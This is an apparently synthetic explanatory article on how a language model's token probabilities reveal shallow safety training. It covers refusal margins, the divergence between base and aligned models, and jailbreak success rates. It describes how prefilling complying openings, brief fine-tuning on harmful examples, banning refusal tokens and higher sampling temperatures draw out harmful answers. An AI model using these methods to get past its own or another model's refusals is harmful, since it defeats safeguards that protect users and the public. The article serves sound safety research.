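# What a language model's output probabilities reveal about gaps in its safety training

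## Output probabilities, safety training and refusal

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, for instance for help building a weapon. The model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other answer, and it refuses because refusing words had a higher probability than helpful ones. The helpful words still have some probability, and its size at different points in the answer is evidence of what the safety training changed and what it did not change.

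### From scores to answers

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. At each step the model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total, so the probabilities add up to one and none is exactly zero. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a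 difference of 0.3 makes "all" about 1.35 times as likely as "the".

Once a token is in place, the model takes the lengthened text as its new input and computes a fresh set of probabilities. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token, with a probability on each branch. This tree is the model's likelihood landscape for that prompt. Any single long answer has a tiny probability, so it is usually more useful to consider the total probability of a class of answers, such as all refusals. Nobody can compute these totals by listing the whole tree, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion branches after two tokens.

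A decoding method uses these probabilities to choose each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same answer to a given prompt every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. Sampling is the usual method because greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text.

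A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which makes sampling nearly greedy. At a temperature of 10, all four words have probabilities between 0.23 and 0.27. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common way to do this, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

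### What safety training optimises

A base model has learned only to predict text. An aligned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B (2023). GPT-4 judged the base model's answers harmful for 68.6% of the instructions and the aligned model's for none.

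Developers carry out safety training with a few standard methods, which Lambert (2025) describes in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of the desired answers, including refusals. It minimises the sum of −log P over the tokens of each example, which pushes up the probability of every token in the example.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers according to those preferences. The language model then writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers,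 each measured relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.

That frozen copy, the reference model, also serves as an anchor. Reward models are imperfect, and a language model that chases their scores without restraint can end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

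D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when P gives high probability to outcomes that Q considers very unlikely. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence of the new model from the reference, where the developer sets β. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point.

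Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, and it bears directly on refusals:

new(y | x) = reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal new model scales each answer's probability under the reference model up or down according to its reward. Since rewards are finite, the scaling factor is never zero, so the new model can still write any answer the reference model could. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between a refusal and a harmful answer, and the refusal earns a reward higher by 4β. The optimal model then gives the refusal a probability of 0.982 and the harmful answer 0.018. Real training only approximates this optimum, but even if training reached it, some probability would remain on harmful answers.

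### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to draw out behaviour that a model would otherwise refuse. Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it gets the model to answer. A judge, most often another language model, decides which requests count as answered. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats attack success as a probability that researchers have to estimate, and describes the judge as an "often highly imperfect" version of their intended success criterion.

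The choice of judge model can change results by several percentage points. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful requests through Llama 3.1 8B (2024) twenty times each, varying the temperature and random seed. Each answer was labelled as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label was 32% with one judge model and 27.3% with another.

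The success rate has a second limitation, which would remain even with a perfect judge. It counts answers without measuring how likely the model was to give them. If the researcher takes one greedy answer per request, a model that gives its refusing token a probability of 0.51 can get the same score as one that gives it 0.999.

### A two-step tree

A toy example illustrates the difference. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in two steps. At the first token, it refuses with probability 0.98 and starts to comply with probability 0.02. If it starts to comply, it then gives a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and a harmless one, such as a vague generality, with probability 0.1. The overall probabilities are therefore 0.98 for a refusal, 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 for a harmful answer and 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 for a harmless one.

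Under greedy decoding the model always refuses, so testing only the greedy answer reveals no problem. But its harmful reachability, the total probability of the continuations that a judge would call harmful, is 0.018. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful reachability this way and estimates it for real models.

A probability of 0.018 is about one harmful answer in 56 samples. The chance of seeing at least one is 17% in ten samples and 84% in a hundred. At a temperature of 2, the odds at each step shrink to their square roots, so 49 to 1 in favour of refusing becomes 7 to 1, and 9 to 1 in favour of harm becomes 3 to 1. The probability of a harmful answer is then 0.125 × 0.75, or about 0.094, which is about five times what it was. At the ordinary temperature of 1, top-p sampling with *p* at 0.95 prevents the harmful answer from ever appearing, because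 the refusing token passes the threshold alone and the sampler discards the other branch, although the model's own probabilities are unchanged.

Real models also depart from their greedy refusals when sampled. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that each of seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) refused under greedy decoding, and drew ten samples for each prompt at a temperature of 1. At least one of the ten was a coherent non-refusal for 3% of the prompts with Llama-3.1-8B (2024), the lowest figure, and for 17% with Qwen2.5-7B (2024), the highest. At a temperature of 2, the Llama figure rose to 16%. These figures don't measure harm, because some of the prompts were benign ones that the models had refused needlessly, and an answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless. They are also a poor basis for ranking the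 models, which ran with different rules for excluding unlikely tokens. Qwen2.5-7B ran with a strict rule, top-p at 0.8, which removes every alternative to a token that has a probability of 0.8 or more. Its departures from refusal must therefore have begun where the leading token had a probability below 0.8, compared with 0.98 in the toy tree.

### Three senses in which safety training can be thin

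People often call safety training thin or superficial without saying which of several things they mean. The tree helps to separate them.

One is a small refusal margin, where the margin is the logit of the top refusing token minus the logit of the top complying token at the first output position. In the toy tree, the margin is the natural logarithm of 49, about 3.9. If the first split were 0.55 to 0.45, it would be only 0.2. Greedy decoding would still refuse every time, but harmful reachability would be 0.405, and a slight nudge to the logits would turn the refusal into compliance.

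Another gap is that safety training can change only the first few tokens of an answer. In the toy example, the base model might refuse with probability 0.3 at the first token and, once it has started to comply, go on to harm with probability 0.9. Training would then have raised the first probability to 0.98 and left the second unchanged. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model would be 1.09 at the first token and zero on the complying branch after it. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. A wide margin at the first token doesn't help if someone can bypass that token. Prefilling does this by fixing the opening tokens of the answer, so that the model continues from the complying branch. The probability of harm is then 0.9, however rarely the model would have started to comply on its own.

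Lastly, safety training may cover too narrow a range of requests. Each prompt has its own tree of possible outputs, so training may have changed little at any position in the tree for a different request, or for the same request in other words. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) summarises a 2023 analysis by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt that gives a reason to expect this. According to that analysis, a model's general abilities come from vast and varied text and its safety training from far less, so the abilities carry over to kinds of request where the refusals do not.

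How consistently a model refuses varies a great deal with the subject, at least in small models. In Larsen's experiments on open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, but there were only 15 of them, and Larsen sorted requests into subjects by keyword, so the contrast is rough. It may also reflect how unclear the line is on copyright more than any gap in the training data.

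The table varies the toy tree to show each case, using invented numbers. The last column gives the probability of harm when prefilling forces a complying first token.

| Variant | Refuses at first token | Harmful once complying | Greedy answer | Harmful reachability | Harm after prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 0.98 | 0.9 | Refusal | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| Small margin | 0.55 | 0.9 | Refusal | 0.405 | 0.9 |
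| Training also reaches the second token | 0.98 | 0.1 | Refusal | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Request outside the training's coverage | 0.30 | 0.9 | Harmful | 0.63 | 0.9 |

The first three rows look the same from the greedy answer alone, but the probabilities make them easy to tell apart. This is one reason so much of the research uses open-weight models, where researchers can inspect every logit. Coverage is harder to check, because a researcher can examine the tree for any given request but has no list of all the requests someone might make, and the gaps could be anywhere among them.

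A model's output probabilities may help locate gaps in its refusals, because the model assigns a probability to the text of a request just as it does to the text of an answer. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under the model, with low values for likely text. If the gaps lay mainly in strange, high-perplexity strings, a filter for such input might catch most of them. Gaps in low-perplexity text would be more troubling, since ordinary users could come across them by accident. Do the model's probabilities show where its refusals have a small margin, where they stop short in the answer, and which requests they fail to cover?

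## How much safety training changes each output position

In the toy tree, safety training changed only the first token. Anyone with the base and aligned versions of an open-weight model can check whether real training does the same by giving both the same text and comparing their probabilities at every position.

### Comparing two models token by token

Take a request x and a fixed answer y. At position k, both models receive the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and each computes probabilities for the next token. The divergence at that position, averaged over many pairs of request and answer, is

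D_k = average over (x, y) of D( aligned(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) ‖ base(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) )

where the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary. Neither model chooses any of the text, so the comparison works for answers that one of them would almost never produce.

Qi and colleagues measured the divergence within harmful answers. They paired each of the 330 harmful instructions in their HEx-PHI benchmark with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024), the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, and most of the change was in those opening tokens.

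*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B (2024), with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. If only one token matters at a position, training that raises its probability from 0.15 to 0.98 produces a divergence of about 1.8, while raising it from 0.55 to 0.98 produces about 0.5. Training therefore changed the later positions in this model too, though less than the early ones.

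### What a refusing opening does to a base model

Refusals are formulaic. On HEx-PHI, the aligned Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its answers with one of two phrases, and an aligned Gemma-7B began 96.7% with a single phrase. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all of the aligned Llama-2-7B's refusals of 50 other harmful requests began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

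Qi and colleagues tested how much refusal depends on such an opening by starting the base models' answers with a refusal phrase and letting the models continue. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base (2023) | Gemma-7B base (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
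| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Once an answer opens with a refusal, a base model tends to keep refusing, because text that opens that way usually does. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing only its opening words. Suppose training made the base Llama-2-7B open 99% of its answers with a refusal phrase after which only 2.1% of answers are harmful, and changed nothing else. Even if every other answer were harmful, the harmful share would fall from 68.6% to about 3.1% (0.99 × 0.021 + 0.01). A developer who looked only at ordinary answers would see a model that refuses almost everything it should.

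The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, and the divergence curve is the evidence that training took it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this pattern to formally define shallow alignment. But training also made the model more likely to follow through on a refusal it had begun. When the response already started with "I cannot", the base Llama-2-7B still gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time, while the aligned version gave none.

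### How fast fine-tuning undoes it

If refusal depends mainly on the opening tokens, a small amount of further training on those tokens should remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps (updates of the model's parameters), 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

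During fine-tuning on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were both largest at the first few tokens. The gradient determines how strongly each token changes the model's parameters. The fine-tuned model also diverged most from the aligned model at the start of the answer.

For a token with probability P, the loss is −ln P and the gradient with respect to the token's logit has size 1 − P, so both shrink as P rises. In the toy tree, the complying first token has probability 0.02, so its loss is 3.9 and its gradient 0.98. The harmful second token already has probability 0.9, so its loss is 0.11 and its gradient 0.1. The gradient from fine-tuning is therefore almost ten times larger at the first token than at the second.

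Harmless data can have a similar effect. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and attack success reached 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% after more than 600. On a dataset of dialogue summaries, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. The gradients were again largest at the first tokens. The aligned model had learned to open helpful answers with a cheerful stock phrase, whereas the examples in these datasets went straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that correcting this mismatch also disturbed the openings of refusals, which occupy the same positions. The early rise in attack success is consistent with this.

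Two later papers report related patterns. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuned models stayed safer when their first few token distributions changed less on harmful prompts. In *DataShield* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmless examples that posed little risk to safety stayed close to the original aligned model at each token. Both results are correlations, and a model that has changed less overall would probably keep more of its refusals.

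### Which words changed

KL divergence measures how much the output probabilities change but doesn't show which tokens are involved. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a simpler measure that does. They generated greedy answers to 1,000 instructions with an aligned model, then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the aligned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

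The remaining tokens, between 5% and 8% depending on the pair of models, were mostly stylistic words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember". Refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot" were also common. Most of the factual content was in tokens on which the two models agreed. The training method affects how many tokens shift. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same ranking to models trained for reasoning and found substantially smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

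Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, looked specifically for the tokens behind refusals. They had the aligned Qwen2.5-7B (2024) respond to harmful questions, ran the base version over the same responses, and gave every token v in the vocabulary a score:

d(v) = average over requests and positions t of [ aligned(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) − base(v | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ]

They called the 50 tokens with the highest scores safety tokens. The top ten were "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Hardly any of them has much to do with safety outside a refusal.

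To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues changed their logits at every step while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful prompts from another benchmark. Without changes, the attack success rate was 33.5%. Adding 5 to each of the 50 logits, which multiplies each token's odds against any untouched token by about 148, cut the rate to 0.5%. Banning the 50 tokens raised it to 41.5%. When they boosted or banned 50 random tokens instead, the rates were 35.0% and 34.0%, respectively.

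Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal relies on a limited set of tokens and that the model cannot refuse effectively in other words. The first claim has better support than the second. Boosting the tokens almost eliminated harmful answers, but banning them raised the rate of harmful answers by only eight percentage points, so most of the safe answers stayed safe without "I", "cannot" or a comma. The random tokens are also a weak control, because most tokens in a large vocabulary are so improbable at any given step that adding 5 to their logits will rarely bring them into the answer. Fifty words as common as the refusal tokens would have made a fairer comparison.

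### The same early peak on harmless prompts

Lin and colleagues found that the divergence between base and aligned models also fell with position on 1,000 general instructions. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average within the base model's top five. Towards the end of an answer, the base model's probability for that choice could be close to 1. An early peak in divergence is therefore not by itself a sign of safety training.

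The peak has at least two ordinary causes. First, base models haven't learned to behave as assistants and, as Lin and colleagues note, may repeat a question or add new ones instead of answering it. Any training that teaches the model to answer will therefore change the first tokens. Second, openings are harder to predict than what follows, since there are more ways to start an answer than to finish a half-written sentence. When the preceding words already determine the next one, two models will agree regardless of their training. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-70B (2023), Gemma-2-27B (2024) and OLMo-7B (2024), and found that they disagreed more often where the base model's predictions were less certain.

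Bach and colleagues compared harmful contexts with ordinary instructions by counting, at each position, the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. Harmful contexts had about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary instructions. The count was 40% to 50% higher in harmful contexts throughout, but it fell in both cases. By this measure, safety training adds to the changes at every position but does not account for the early peak.

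The comparison has several weaknesses. The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, while the aligned model came from the earlier Llama 3 release. The harmful answers also had prefilled openings. And since each model's probabilities add up to one, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability wherever the two models differ. Bach and colleagues treat these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training, but a high count could equally come from a position that training had changed a great deal.

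A better way to isolate refusal is to compare a model with a version of itself that already has the same conversational habits. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, did this with Qwen3-0.6B (2025). They gave one copy an extra instruction to steer it towards safety and left the other unchanged. They then compared the two copies' probabilities at each token of the unchanged copy's answers to 500 harmful requests. The divergence spiked within the first ten tokens and decayed after the thirtieth. General instruction tuning cannot explain this peak, because both copies had the same tuning. The divergence also depended on the token itself. Words that open a compliant answer, and formatting marks that start a title or bold text, had far higher divergence than was typical for their positions.

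The largest change can also come later in the output. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025) write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. They trained the models in this format with reinforcement learning and measured the divergence from the models' output in the same format before this training. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before the training, much as a refusing phrase had steered the base models of Qi and colleagues. The change is largest near the point where the model decides whether to help, which is the opening in an ordinary chat answer.

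The divergence can also persist throughout a response. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and rewarded safety in both the reasoning and the final answer. The divergence from the model before this training stayed high throughout responses to harmful prompts and very low on general ones. Whether the divergence is concentrated early therefore depends on the training method, and the low values on general prompts show that comparison with the right reference model can clearly isolate a safety-specific change.

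### What a low average can hide

A low average divergence over later positions can understate the effect of training, because a few large changes may barely raise the average. Suppose that at one position in 50, training raises the probability of a token that breaks off a harmful answer from 0.01 to 0.9. The divergence at that position is 3.8, but if nothing else changes, the average over all 50 is only 0.08, even though nine out of ten harmful answers would stop at that point.

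Small changes can also add up. Suppose the base model has a 0.001 chance of breaking off at each token and training raises it to 0.02. The divergence at each position is only 0.04, but over 100 tokens the chance of not breaking off falls from 90% to 13%.

The direction of the divergence also matters. D(aligned ‖ base) weights each token by the aligned model's probability, so it responds strongly to tokens that training promoted and weakly to those it suppressed. If training cuts a harmful word's probability from 0.1 to 0.001, a hundredfold reduction, D(aligned ‖ base) is 0.10, while D(base ‖ aligned) is 0.37. A model that had learned to avoid a few dangerous details deep in an answer might therefore show very little divergence on the curve Qi and colleagues plotted.

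Therefore, only a test of behaviour, not the curve, can establish that the later tokens offer no protection. For the aligned Llama-2-7B, such a test supports the shallow reading. Prefilling a handful of harmful tokens makes the model continue harmfully in a large share of cases.

### Answers the aligned model would never write

Studies of this kind differ in whose text they use, which affects what they can detect. Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used the aligned model's own answers. On harmful requests these are mostly refusals, and the later tokens of a refusal show little divergence because the base model also continues a refusal once it has begun. That agreement is harmless, but low divergence late in a harmful answer means that the aligned model continues the answer much as the base model would.

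Qi and colleagues could observe this only by supplying harmful answers from another model. Their result describes what the aligned model would do if it were already partway through such an answer, but doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use. They also examined only one harmful answer per request, in GPT-3.5 Turbo's wording, out of an enormous number of possible ones. Qi and colleagues say that shallow alignment doesn't explain every vulnerability. For example, if the model never refuses a particular request, a user doesn't need to get it past the opening of its answer.

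The choice of text also affects what the "budget" means. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers that the aligned model itself writes:

D( aligned(· | x) ‖ base(· | x) ) = Σ_k average over y from the aligned model of D( aligned(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) ‖ base(· | x, y₁ … y_{k−1}) )

This sum weights harmful answers by how often the aligned model produces them. In the toy tree, the first token contributes 1.09. If training also cuts the probability of harm at the second token on the complying branch from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence there is 1.76. The model reaches that token only 2% of the time, so the total rises by just 0.035. Measured on the model's own answers, the deeply trained and shallow versions would look almost identical, although after prefilling the deeply trained version gives a harmful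 answer 10% of the time and the shallow one 90%.

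## The margin between refusing and complying at the first token

The divergence between base and aligned models peaks at the start of an answer. The refusal margin *m*, the logit of the top refusing token R minus that of the top complying token C, turns the change at the very first token into odds:

P(R) / P(C) = e^m

The two tokens are equally likely when the margin is zero, and the complying token is more likely when it is negative. Each one-unit increase in the margin multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.7.

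### How far training moves the margin

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the margin in the base and aligned versions of three small models. They gave both versions the same 520 harmful requests in the aligned model's chat format. They compiled two lists of tokens based on how models begin their responses to harmful and harmless questions. The refusing list has 24 entries, such as "cannot", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and the complying list has eight, such as "Sure" and "Certainly". The table gives the median margins, with the odds of the refusing token against the complying one.

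| Model (2024) | Base margin | Aligned margin | Base odds | Aligned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 1 to 45 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 2.2 to 1 | 330,000 to 1 |
| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | 11 to 1 | 2.7 million to 1 |

Depending on the model, training widened the margin on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests. The average increase was 5.0 for Qwen, 11.4 for Llama and 11.6 for Gemma. These increases multiply the odds by roughly 150, 90,000 and 110,000. In the exact solution to the RLHF problem, the log-odds between two answers rise by the difference in their rewards divided by β. If each opening led to a single fixed answer and RLHF caused the whole increase, the Llama figure would mean a reward difference of 11.4β.

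The three models look much more alike under greedy decoding than these odds suggest. The first token was on the refusing list for 92.1% to 98.8% of the requests, depending on the model. A test that recorded only whether a model refused would therefore give Qwen2.5-0.5B a similar score to Llama-3.2-1B, even though Llama's median odds are about 70,000 times higher. Qwen's margin was 1.5 or less on half of the requests, well below the toy tree's 3.9.

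The positive base margins for Llama and Gemma don't show that those base models refuse. The refusing list includes "No", "not" and "However", which can open almost any text, and the base models that Qi and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to most harmful requests. The change in margin from the base to the aligned model is better evidence than either margin alone, because both margins use the same list.

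Comparisons between model families are much less reliable. When Li and Liu repeated the measurement across more models with a different choice of tokens, the margins were largest for Qwen and smallest for Llama (2 to 4). They advise comparing margins only within a model, since the scale depends on the word list and on how each model divides text into tokens. They also report that storing a model's parameters at lower precision can change the margin substantially, though they did not study this systematically.

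### What temperature does to the odds

Temperature divides every logit, so it divides the margin too:

odds at temperature T = e^(m/T)

At a temperature of 2, Qwen's 4.5 to 1 becomes 2.1 to 1, Llama's 330,000 to 1 becomes about 570 to 1, and Gemma's 2.7 million to 1 becomes about 1,600 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which gives Qwen 20 to 1 and Llama about 100 billion to 1. Temperature changes how often sampling picks the less likely token, but it never changes the sign of the margin, so it cannot make the complying token the more likely of the two.

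Larsen ran each harmful request five times at each of four temperatures. Across four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the average share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B (2024), it rose from 5.1% to 23.6%. Full compliance was still rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers, possibly because some of the more random answers were too incoherent to be useful.

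A first-token margin like the median for Llama-3.2-1B could not produce that much variation, because at odds of 330,000 to 1, five samples would almost never differ in their choice between the two top tokens. The variation must instead come from requests with much smaller margins, openings that are on neither list, choices made later in the answer, or the judge.

Judge error explains only part of the figure at temperature 0. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five greedy runs for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B (2024) for 17.6%. The likely cause is that graphics processors round sums slightly differently from run to run, which can change the greedy choice wherever two logits are nearly tied. A refusal with a margin close to zero may therefore be unstable even without sampling.

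### What a single position misses

The margin compares only two tokens. Suppose a model gives its top refusing token a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" a probability of 0.000002. The margin is 12.6, which looks very safe. But if "The" has a probability of 0.2 and opens a direct answer to the request, the model starts to comply one time in five.

Real models often begin their answers this way. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B (2024) each of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity ten times. Among the answers that were not refusals, 31.2% began with "The" and 28.2% with "To". Neither word is on Li and Liu's complying list. Models may open with words like "Sure" more often when asked for instructions than when asked factual questions, but a list built around such words will miss some compliance in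 both cases.

The openings of refusals are easier to recognise. In the same experiment, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other answers. For Qwen3-8B (2025), 94.4% of refusals began with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8% of other answers. These figures somewhat overstate how well the first token identifies refusals, because Epifantsev and colleagues found refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Refusals were also rare, so other answers made up a noticeable share of those with these openings. About 87% of the Llama answers that began with "I" were refusals, compared with only about 60% of the Qwen answers that began with "I" or "As".

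The same token "I" complicates Li and Liu's count of first-token refusals because it can begin either an apology or an offer of help. Their refusing list doesn't include "I" alone, and its only phrase starting with "I" is "I am programmed". They attribute most of the uncounted cases to openings such as "I'm sorry, but", so the exact percentage depends on how "I" is counted.

Comparing only the top token from each list can also mislead when the probability is spread over several words. If ten refusing tokens have a probability of 0.05 each and one complying token has 0.3, the margin is −1.8 and greedy decoding picks the complying token. Yet the refusing tokens total 0.5, so sampling would pick one of them more often than the complying token. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) avoids this problem by summing the probabilities of all refusing tokens, and of all complying tokens, at each position.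 The paper studies diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, but the same sum works for ordinary models.

The margin also depends on the whole prompt, including any instructions about format. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually refused when answering in its own words, and added four possible answers to each. The probability of "I" at the first token was about 0.5. When they added an instruction to reply with a single letter, it fell to about 0.05 and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75, although the subject of the question was the same. The complying tokens in this format are "A", "B", "C" and "D", so a margin based on "Sure" and "Certainly" would barely reflect this change.

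Finally, the first token doesn't determine the rest of the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the one in the written answer for 51.4% of questions with the chat version of Llama-2-7B (2023). Refusals are more formulaic than those answers, but the first token doesn't reliably predict them even when developers train it to. In *Refusal Tokens* (2024), models learned to begin every refusal with a special marker. The marker made a refusal very likely but didn't guarantee one, so the experiments still relied on a judge model to count refusals.

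### Following the margin through the answer

One remedy is to compute the margin at every step of the answer. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, do this with a method they call Temporal Logit Observability. It needs no extra training and no access to the model's internal activations. At each step *t*, the score is

S(t) = mean of the 10 highest complying logits − mean of the 10 highest refusing logits

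Park and colleagues break fixed lists of 21 complying and 26 refusing phrases into tokens and use those tokens' logits. The score has the opposite sign to the refusal margin, so a positive score means the complying tokens lead. The crossing time is the first step at which the score falls below zero.

Subtracting one group's logits from the other's matters because logits tend to rise and fall together. In 11 of the 12 test conditions, the averages for the two groups had a correlation of 0.979. Park and colleagues tested how well each measure separated successful attacks from failed ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The difference between the groups, averaged over the answer, had an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for the refusing logits alone and 0.518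 for the complying logits alone.

The full experiment covered four models from 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. Park and colleagues tested each model against three types of attack: a conversation that builds up to the request over several turns, an optimised string of tokens added to the request, and a fixed template wrapped around it. Each of the 12 combinations of model and attack used the same 60 harmful requests with greedy decoding. The judge model, Llama Guard 3, classified 285 of the 720 answers (39.6%) as successful attacks.

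The table shows how well several measures predicted success, first with all 720 answers pooled and then as an average over the 12 combinations.

| Measure | Pooled AUC | Average AUC within a combination |
|---|---|---|
| Score before the first token | 0.680 | 0.705 |
| Mean score over the first three tokens | 0.723 | 0.705 |
| Mean score over the first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean score over the whole answer | 0.758 | 0.750 |
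| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Search for refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |

In the pooled results, the first five tokens predict an attack's outcome clearly better than the first token alone, so the outcome can be partly predicted long before the answer is complete. Crossing time is a slightly better predictor, but a late crossing takes more than five tokens to observe. In one example with Mistral, a failed attack crossed into refusal at the fifth token, while a successful attack with the same request did not cross until the forty-second.

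The gains are smaller in the second column, which gives the AUC within a given model and attack. Extending the measure from one token to five raises the AUC only from 0.705 to 0.717, and crossing time does worse than the keyword search. Much of the pooled gain must therefore come from differences between the combinations, some of which have both higher scores and more successful attacks. The results also vary widely. For optimised strings, crossing time reached an AUC of 0.987 on Llama, where only five attacks succeeded, and 0.519 on Qwen, which is almost chance.

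### Similar success rates, different paths

Park and colleagues argue that the scores can also distinguish attacks that succeed equally often. Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so they convert each one to a relative position:

relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

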